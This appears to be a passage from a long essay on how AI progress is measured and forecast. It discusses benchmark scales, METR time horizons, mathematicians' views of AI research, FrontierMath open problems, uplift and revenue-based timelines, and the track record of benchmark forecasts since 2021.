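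Time horizons share this problem even though minutes are a real unit, because the size of an advance depends on whether it is measured in minutes or in doublings. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all previous progress in AI put together, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 in 2019 and Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that doublings are closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder. In that case, exponential growth in horizons partly reflects how people slow down on hard problems.

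The gaps between models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve of the same family. Other curves could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Both the index and METR's graph show progress speeding up in 2024, and Lewis offers an explanation that he calls far from conclusive. Newer, harder tests seem to separate models more sharply than older ones, so steady improvement would look faster once models reached them. If he is right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears.

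A forecaster can accept nearly all of this and still make predictions. If the logarithm of the time horizon keeps rising in a straight line, the forecaster can predict when the horizon will pass 167 hours. Redrawing the graph on another scale would bend the line but wouldn't change the date. However, the forecaster can no longer say that AI will by then be a particular number of times more capable.

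Specialists don't have an interval scale either, so a mathematician who calls a new model "twice as good" has no better basis for saying so than people impressed by the graph. Lewis does allow that people can often compare gaps as well as rank things. Most would agree, for instance, that the difference in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is larger than the difference between Iceland and the United States. So a specialist can reasonably judge that one release was a bigger advance than another. For the general public, though, Lewis thinks economic indicators are perhaps the least bad summary.

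### What mathematicians do besides proving theorems

Litt described to Epoch AI in detail what research in mathematics involves. He sees his job as understanding things, and a proof as a test of whether he has understood. He said some theorems matter because other results follow from them, while others matter mainly because proving them required learning something new. He also thinks much of the most important mathematics consists of unproved conjectures.

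He also said that mathematicians get to know a new object by playing with it and working out examples and special cases. After some months, they have intuitions about it that they can barely put into words. Published papers contain little of this, which may be one reason training on papers doesn't teach it. He thought a model could read about a new object but could not become familiar with it in this way unless its developer retrained it.

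Litt was looking for four signs of research ability: an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, the beginnings of a theory, and a technique with no obvious published precedent. At the time, he had seen none of these from AI. By April 2026, programs were stating and proving conjectures, so at least one of his signs may have appeared. Someone still has to judge whether those conjectures are interesting, because counting them can't show that.

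Litt also explained why mathematicians give such different reports of the same model. The models of the time were good at proving inequalities and at other problems where it helps to write code. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for a related result in the literature and added a step or two. He advised thinking of a model as one mathematician with particular strengths. Mathematicians' skills are uneven too, and he doubted that anybody else could prove exactly the theorems he proves. But there are thousands of mathematicians and only three or four leading models, which tend to solve the same problems, so one model seldom makes up for another's weaknesses.

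Research includes much that no benchmark grades, but an AI system doesn't necessarily need all of it to do research. Litt said that most mathematicians don't have many new ideas, and that the great theories rest on a lot of patient work by people who go through examples and notice patterns. He expected automating that work to be "a really big deal", even if the system fell short of a typical professional. He also defended proofs that succeed by checking many cases, as the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem did. Specialists accept such work as a contribution, so a system can have research-level skill without any taste.

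### Practising for the test

Benchmark scores and research ability could diverge partly because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning often uses a program to grade the model's attempts, so it most directly improves the skills that a program can grade. Benchmarks need a grading program too, so developers can train on almost any kind of task that a benchmark includes. In its January 2026 note, METR gives this as one reason gradable tasks tend to overstate real-world performance. To avoid the problem, a test designer would have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies build for their own training.

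This differs from contamination, because the model may never have seen the test and really has become better at tasks of that type. But its score is now a weaker guide to its other abilities. Similarly, marks in a French exam are a fair guide to who can hold a conversation in French, until a school starts drilling its pupils on past papers. The drilled pupils deserve their marks, but they may not speak French as well as other pupils with the same marks.

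Litt thought something similar had happened with mathematics benchmarks, though he attributed it to the models' knowledge rather than to drilling. A person attempting a hard problem usually lacks some intermediate result and has to work out that it might be true, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has absorbed the literature can recall that result. He said any person who matched the models' scores on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, and the models plainly weren't.

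Epoch AI's data fit this explanation only partly. FrontierMath's problem writers rate each problem for the background knowledge, length of working and creativity it requires. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5 both did worse on problems that needed more background and more working, while the creativity rating made no difference. Litt and his interviewers took this as a sign that the benchmark was failing to test creativity. But if the models were succeeding mainly through knowledge, they should have done well on problems that demand a lot of it. The ratings may be poor, since Litt observed that people who set out to write a hard problem often write one that is hard only for them.

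Events in 2026 have weakened the stronger forms of the argument, because AI's benchmark scores and research results improved together, even if the scores didn't measure research. The best score on FrontierMath more than doubled by September, and by November AI had gone from solving minor open problems to playing a central part in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A model can succeed on gradable tasks without having research skill, as when its code passes every test and a project's maintainers still refuse to merge it. But a middling result apparently doesn't rule out research skill either. Litt told Epoch AI that the main obstacle was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person months. He expected high-quality mathematical research once they could do software projects of about six months, or roughly 1,000 working hours. The longest horizon METR had measured by November 2026 was 27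 hours. A mathematician worked on the Riemann proof with Claude, so it isn't quite the autonomous research that Litt had in mind, but anyone who waited for a six-month horizon before crediting models with research skill would have been far too late.

### When to trust a specialist's judgment

Specialists are useful here only if they can recognise good research. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that experts make predictable mistakes, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgments are often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and that it develops only when the situation offers regular cues (signs that reliably go with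 particular outcomes) and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

A nurse in a neonatal unit meets both conditions, because sick infants show early signs of infection and she soon learns whether her suspicion was right. Some nurses can therefore detect an infection before the blood test does. A stock picker does not meet both, because any reliable public sign of a share's future would already be reflected in its price.

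The expert's own confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell who would succeed. Reports from the officer school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

Kahneman and Klein cite earlier research that lists mathematicians among the professions with genuine expertise, and it is easy to see why. A mathematician who reads a proof has all the evidence on the page, and a false step stays false. Feedback starts with a student's first marked homework and continues throughout a career, as colleagues find mistakes or a faulty lemma leads to nonsense later. A referee can take months, but the feedback is usually clear.

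The same mathematician is less reliable at judging whether a correct proof matters. Litt suggested to Epoch AI that one way to find out whether a proof contains a really new idea is to wait five years and count the results that others have proved with it. That feedback is slow, and opinions shift once the answer is known. Litt and a colleague, Aaron Landesman, solved a problem that had been open for 40 years and didn't publish the solution in the *Annals of Mathematics* because, in hindsight, it was not that interesting. People are even more tempted to decide that a problem was easy all along when an AI solves it. To counter this, Litt suggests asking whether he would have been excited if a person had sent him the same proof. Mathematicians could also record how hard and how interesting a problem is before anyone solves it.

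AI can also make the cues that experts use less reliable. Specialists learned their shortcuts on human work, when fluent prose was better evidence of understanding than it is now. Litt counted 12 or 13 papers on the Hodge conjecture, another famous unsolved problem, posted online in September and October of one year. All but one were nonsense, and from their style he was confident that AI had written them. An expert could once dismiss such a paper in ten seconds, because people who wrote nonsense about the Hodge conjecture rarely sounded like mathematicians. Now the introduction may be sensible, and the expert has to read to the middle.

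Lee points out that, outside mathematics, people often disagree about whether a human colleague did good work on a project that lasted weeks or months, and there is no reason to expect them to agree more about an AI. A programmer who reviews a small change to familiar code therefore meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than one who assesses the design of a whole system, where faults may take years to show.

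Predicting when a breakthrough will come meets neither condition. Litt said that when André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves in the 1940s, mathematicians expected a proof of the original to follow soon. About eighty years later, it is still unproven. Weil's proof did suggest what a proof of the original might look like, but it gave hardly any information about when one would arrive. Feedback is even scarcer, because a mathematician may read thousands of proofs in a career but see only a handful of great conjectures resolved, too few to learn from. When Epoch AI asked Litt what he was using to draw his trend line for AI, he replied, "Primarily vibes." His bet that AI won't produce papers of *Annals* quality by 2030 is a judgment of this kind.

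He did mention that some computational number theorists predict reasonably well the year in which someone will solve a particular problem. They work out how much computing power the problem needs and extrapolate the growth of computers. They succeed because they know exactly what limits progress on the problem and can measure it.

A mathematician can be excellent at judging proofs and poor at predicting when AI will produce them. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, can be reliable on unpaid bills and much less so on signs of fraud. Neither the expert nor the audience can easily tell where the skill stops, so a mathematician's reputation for judging proofs makes her guess about AI in 2035 sound better founded than it is.

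Their analysis only partly supports people who prefer formulas. They agree that formulas beat experts where cues are weak, but add that changing conditions can make a formula obsolete, which is a real danger with AI.

Self-estimates are probably inaccurate too, because workers get almost no feedback on them. Litt suspected that many colleagues were misreporting how much AI helped them.

If Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to AI, specialists should judge existing AI work more accurately than they forecast AI's advances, and they should judge whether the work is correct more reliably than whether it is important. The record since 2022 would contradict this if specialists predicted the timing of AI's advances well or often misjudged the work they examined.

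## The case for counting finished work

A third group would judge AI by the work it has completed that people wanted done, rather than by test scores or opinions about its ability. They could count open problems solved, code that maintainers have merged, laboratory experiments that novices completed with AI help, or revenue.

The best argument for counting finished work is that it measures research directly. Anyone who offers a benchmark score as evidence of research skill has to show that the score predicts the ability to do research, but a new theorem needs no such argument because proving new theorems is research. Dan Romik, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, therefore calls a set of unsolved problems an "organic" benchmark rather than a "synthetic" one.

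Unsolved problems also avoid some of the faults of ordinary tests. Training data can't contain an answer that nobody has found, although it may include an overlooked paper with most of the answer. Developers can train a model on similar problems, but any new theorem it proves is still a contribution to mathematics.

A single success shows that AI can do a piece of work at least once. Failures are harder to interpret, because perhaps nobody tried very hard or the problem has no solution.

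### Unsolved problems as test items

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 problems and expanded it to 50 in July. Working mathematicians propose the problems. For the first 14, they also estimated how many colleagues had seriously attempted each one, and the estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They guessed how long the person best suited to each problem would need for an even chance of solving it, and these guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. According to Epoch AI's January announcement, *FrontierMath*, many of them thought these guesses might be no better than noise.

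An editorial board made up of Romik, Daniel Litt and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester then reviews each proposal. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four tiers of importance, and a problem must reach at least the lowest.

| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least ten years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were this good |
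| Major advance | The typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it |

A computer must also be able to check the answer. One of the first 14 problems, in the "major advance" tier, was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, called M23. No known method could find one, but a program can quickly test a candidate. Sometimes mathematicians want a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test directly. The AI system then has to supply an algorithm, and the program tries it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Epoch AI tests these programs, called verifiers, on variants of the problems with known solutions.

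Each leading model gets four attempts at each problem, with up to a million tokens (word fragments) of output per attempt. If the verifier accepts an answer, a mathematician still has to confirm it before Epoch AI adds it to the main count. Epoch AI then retires the problem, because later models could look up the solution. It therefore publishes no percentage scores for individual models, which leaves no scores to convert into log-odds and extrapolate.

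The need for a checkable answer excludes a lot of mathematics. Romik pointed out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format but a proof would not, so the most famous AI result of 2026 could not have counted. Some of the 50 problems probably can't be solved at all. Epoch AI's rough guess is at least 10% and probably less than 40%, or 5 to 20 problems. As a result, nobody will know when AI has solved every problem on the list that it could.

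### Solved out of how many?

Impressive results show that AI can make major contributions, but Epoch AI observes that it is hard to tell how common such results are among problems that matter. A fixed list of problems lets researchers count successes as a share of the total.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a release of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The results covered 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate about 9%, or about 6% if only full solutions count.

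In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom picked 68 for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems on a website devoted to questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI systems each had $300 to spend per problem and had to write their proofs in Lean. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

These rates are not comparable because the models, budgets and problems all differed. Even a fixed list of problems gives a success rate only for the kinds of problems its compilers chose.

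### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

People also use real-world results to forecast AI progress. The AI Futures Project tries to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which it defines as an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolated METR's time horizons to make this prediction. It gave less weight to revenue, partly because nobody knew how much revenue would indicate human-level AI.

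By August 2026 the Project had become less satisfied with time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) kept time horizons as one method but added revenue and coding uplift, which they now preferred. By coding uplift they mean how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading AI companies work.

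Their simplest version assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI adds. If U is today's uplift, d is the time (uplift − 1) takes to double, and A is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, the wait is

d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. AI's addition, which is the uplift minus 1, would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

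The answer depends heavily on today's uplift. Here are the dates for three values, with Kokotajlo's other two estimates unchanged.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo's uplift estimate of 2 is a judgment about how much to trust two sources. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 on average.

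The doubling time rests on similar evidence. In surveys seven months apart, Anthropic's employees raised their estimate from 1.25 to 4, so AI's addition grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower.

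They argue that exaggeration by employees matters little unless it has been growing. This holds if employees always exaggerate AI's addition by the same factor, but not if they always overstate their total speed by the same factor. If they always overstated it by 20%, the true uplift would have risen from 1.04 to 3.33, and AI's addition would have doubled about every five weeks.

Other workers' answers imply a slower pace. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The value added by AI therefore doubled about every seven months in the first year, but at the predicted rate it would take about 20 months to double again. These estimates are of value, which METR expects to change less than speed.

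So the Project's favourite method relies mostly on self-estimates, although its subject is work that people really do. Coding is also only part of research. A note by METR (2026) uses a standard formula from economics to convert one kind of uplift into the other. If β is the share of research time spent on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then

research uplift = (coding uplift)^β

A researcher who spends half her time coding and produces four times as much code would do twice as much research. Even if she produced 20 times as much code, she would do only about 4.5 times as much research.

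Lifland and colleagues' revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They extrapolate this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches an Automated Coder. The methods based on revenue, uplift and time horizons all gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo saw as a reason to be somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had chosen them.

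The forecasts soon looked too slow. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from these figures that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November. The group now uses self-reported uplift as only one of several methods. That method still gives a date of mid-2028 for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, while most of the others give 2027.

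### The evidence comes late

Finished work is the last kind of evidence to become available, because somebody has to give the model a real task, wait for the result and check it. A company can run a benchmark on the day it trains a model.

This delay matters most for capability thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is longer than time horizons now take to double.

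For some dangerous skills, waiting for finished work would defeat the purpose of a threshold. If the skill is helping a novice make a virus, the finished work is the virus. A trial with a harmless substitute is still a test rather than finished work, so someone has to show that it predicts success with the dangerous virus.

The delay can be short in mathematics. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October results each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. At that speed, most of the delay comes from waiting for somebody to pose the problem and for others to check the answer.

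### What else affects the count

Finished work also depends on things other than the AI system's ability, and revenue is the clearest case. A company can earn more because customers have learned to use a model it released a year ago, or earn less from a better model because a competitor cut prices. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the problem of competition, and one added that some AI revenue in 2026 came from pilot projects and supplier-financed deals. Such revenue can grow even if the models don't improve.

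Research output has similar problems. Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, so not all of the resulting speed-up is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its computing power, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would raise progress by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI directly caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR's figure is 80%.

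A published proof is much easier for outsiders to check than a company's claim about its own speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

Real gains can also be too small or too spread out to detect. Litt told Epoch AI that older mathematicians generally think Google made mathematics more productive, but that the increase is hard to find. A tool that finds a lemma faster may save time every day without producing more good ideas.

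Even for a solved problem, it can be unclear how much of the work the AI did. When a team found the M23 polynomial with AI help, one member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. In August 2026, Epoch AI recorded the problem as solved by humans, because its rules credited AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and relabelled several. It suggested that anyone who needs to classify each solution as either human or AI should count these as AI, so the number of AI solutions could rise even if no more problems were solved.

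### Specialists still decide what mattered

Counting solved problems also requires some measure of their importance. Binder (2026) makes this point in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* by contrasting the Riemann hypothesis with a batch of very obscure Erdős problems. If each problem counts as one, ten obscure problems outweigh the Riemann hypothesis.

People who count finished work still rely on expert appraisal. A verifier or a Lean proof can settle whether a result is correct, but only specialists can judge whether it matters, and judging importance is the less dependable part of their appraisal.

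Epoch AI's tiers sensibly guard against hindsight, because mathematicians rate each problem before anyone solves it, but the first problem that AI solved shows the limits of this precaution. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had rated it moderately interesting and expected a solution to be publishable. After the AI solved it, he planned to write up the result for a journal. The problem is about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points (AI Beat, 2026).

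In July, Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem from the benchmark, having decided in hindsight that it was not notable enough. The problem's age may have been part of the reason, since it came from a 2019 paper and the lowest tier now required problems to be at least ten years old. Epoch AI may well have been right, but rating problems in advance was supposed to prevent this kind of revision.

In his commentary for Epoch AI, Bloom advises people to read the solutions and what experts write about them, rather than just the scorecard.

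## How experts, forecasters and trend lines did on benchmark questions

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest AI predictions to check, because each has a number, a date and a public result. Researchers have collected them since 2021. Most were too low, some by a wide margin, but one group of about 400 people came close on most of its forecasts for 2025.

### The MATH benchmark, 2021 to 2023

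In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group started a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on a platform called Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would have on each benchmark in June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that the group had published. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the best score was 50.3%.

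The forecasters expected a rise of 0.67 on the log-odds scale, but the actual rise was 2.61, nearly four times as large. They had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. He thinks most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters.

Hypermind limited how wide a range the contest forecasters could give, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026 with no such limit. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by then, and AI reached that level four years early. The contest forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams (68% against a forecast of 57%), but they overestimated how quickly image classifiers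 would get better at coping with deliberately altered pictures.

The MATH forecast looked worse because of unlucky timing. Google released the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Benchmark scores often rise in jumps like this, so how accurate a forecast looks can depend on whether the deadline falls before or after a jump.

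The forecasters also had little trend to extrapolate, because MATH was new and few systems had attempted it. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how other benchmarks did in their first year. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. On that basis, forecasters could reasonably have given a score of 50% on MATH more than a tiny chance, though few would have predicted it.

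Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance of a lower score. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt rated the Metaculus crowd's forecasts as equal to his or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast for 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two methods already published at the time would have given 74.2%.

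Extrapolating from the two known MATH scores would have worked badly. If the log-odds had risen as much in the second year as in the first, the score would have reached 93%. Steinhardt instead listed the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated what each would add. He thought a gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and by his count the actual gain was 18. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. As he says, two good forecasts are a small sample, but because he wrote down his reasoning, others can at least check whether he was right for the right reasons.

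A question's rules can matter as much as the forecast. This question did not allow calculators, and soon after the deadline a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin, because Steinhardt had only hallway conversations from the first year to compare with the second year's written forecasts, which came from different people who could win small prizes for accuracy. He suspects that experts who agree to register a forecast are more likely to be right and also think harder about it. A specialist's numerical forecast for a specific date therefore deserves more trust than a passing remark, even from the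 same specialist.

### The 2022 tournament

Those written forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY, the third benchmark below, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

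| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability, though they too thought all four were unlikely. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would do badly on all four.

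The superforecasters did poorly partly because their information was out of date. In the first round they gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50.3%. That result came out close to the first-round deadline, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may simply have heard of it in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts.

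Optimism about their own subject, rather than knowledge of it, may also explain some of the experts' lead on AI questions. Experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on the tournament's climate technology questions, where they were less accurate. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts also expected cheaper green hydrogen than the superforecasters did, and were further from the true price.

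Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, across all subjects, with known outcomes. The Institute also compared them with two simple rules. A no-change rule predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value, and a trend rule predicts that it will keep changing at its recent rate. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts and may have narrowly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

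This result shows little about AI, although people who favour formulas can cite it. The Institute reports it for all 38 questions together, and says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The best scores on AI benchmarks were changing fast. On MATH, the no-change rule would have predicted about 50% for 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 80% and the true score was higher still, so the experts clearly beat the rule. How well a trend rule would have done depends on how the line is drawn. For example, a straight line through the raw MATH scores from 2021 and 2022 passes 100% by about the middle of 2023.

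### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, asking them to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The benchmarks included RE-Bench, which consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 on RE-Bench matches the code the AI system starts with, and a score of 1 matches a solution by human experts. Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.

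| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A no-change rule, which predicts that scores will stay the same, would have missed by 30 points, or by 40 if it started from the scores before o3. These forecasters therefore easily beat the no-change rule, one of the two rules that individuals in the 2022 tournament could not beat.

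The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced o3 halfway through the survey. o3's score of 24% was already above the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. For the overall median to be 40%, at least half of those who answered afterwards must have said 40% or more. The near-perfect median therefore combines one group whose forecasts were much too low with another that already knew about most of the year's unexpected progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, had registered her predictions about a week before the o3 announcement. FrontierMath was almost the only benchmark on which she was too cautious.

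The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, partly because the survey gave an outdated score. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, but its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that a US government institute had already measured o1 at 45%. Respondents expected a rise of 1.11 in log-odds. The same rise from 45% gives 71%, so the old figure may account for almost half of the 20-point error. Epoch AI attributes the rest to the forecasters' reasoning. Some discussed how hard the benchmark was instead of extrapolating its scores, and others expected companies not to publicize high scores that suggested hacking ability.

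Forecasters overestimated scores only on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the miss, because other analyses had put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10% and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But OpenAI's later audit implied that even perfect code might score only about 84%, below the 88% that the median respondent expected.

Two of the other results depend on which scores are counted. On RE-Bench, Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the result on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher. The starting score was also generous to AI, since AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) lists 0.61 for a model that had 128 half-hour attempts. On OSWorld, Epoch AI corrected its recorded result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

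The respondents were far from typical, since AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But those who expected such machines before 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected them later.

### The LEAP panel and Todd's scoring

The most thorough current source of forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They answer five or six questions a month alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. For many questions they give a median and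 the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the Institute can check how well they judged their own uncertainty. Experts are paid about $167 per survey and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three.

People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Among those who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those the Institute invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed.

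In the first survey, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, so AI passed both forecasts more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more.

In spring 2026, after seeing a lot more progress, the panel was again too cautious about METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

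The panel's answers roughly match the older trend. If the horizon doubles every seven months, 1.5 hours in April becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December. At the faster rate METR had published in January, a doubling every 131 days, it becomes 5.8 hours. METR calculated both rates for 50% horizons, and 80% horizons may grow at a slightly different pace. For the longer term, the experts predicted slower growth than even the older trend. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while doubling every seven months would reach it in September 2027. Superforecasters said 2028.

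Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored its forecasts and his own in October 2026. His forecast of 6 hours for the 80% horizon by the end of the year was close to the faster trend line and seemed on track. His other benchmark forecasts were much too low, even though they were higher than most of the panel's. For the end of 2026, he expected 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. By the end of 2025, the best scores were already about 40% and 53%.

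Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The ranking of superforecasters below experts fits the 2022 tournament, but in the 2026 survey superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on time horizons than experts did. They had also raised their expectations of AI's overall impact since 2025 by about twice as much as experts had.

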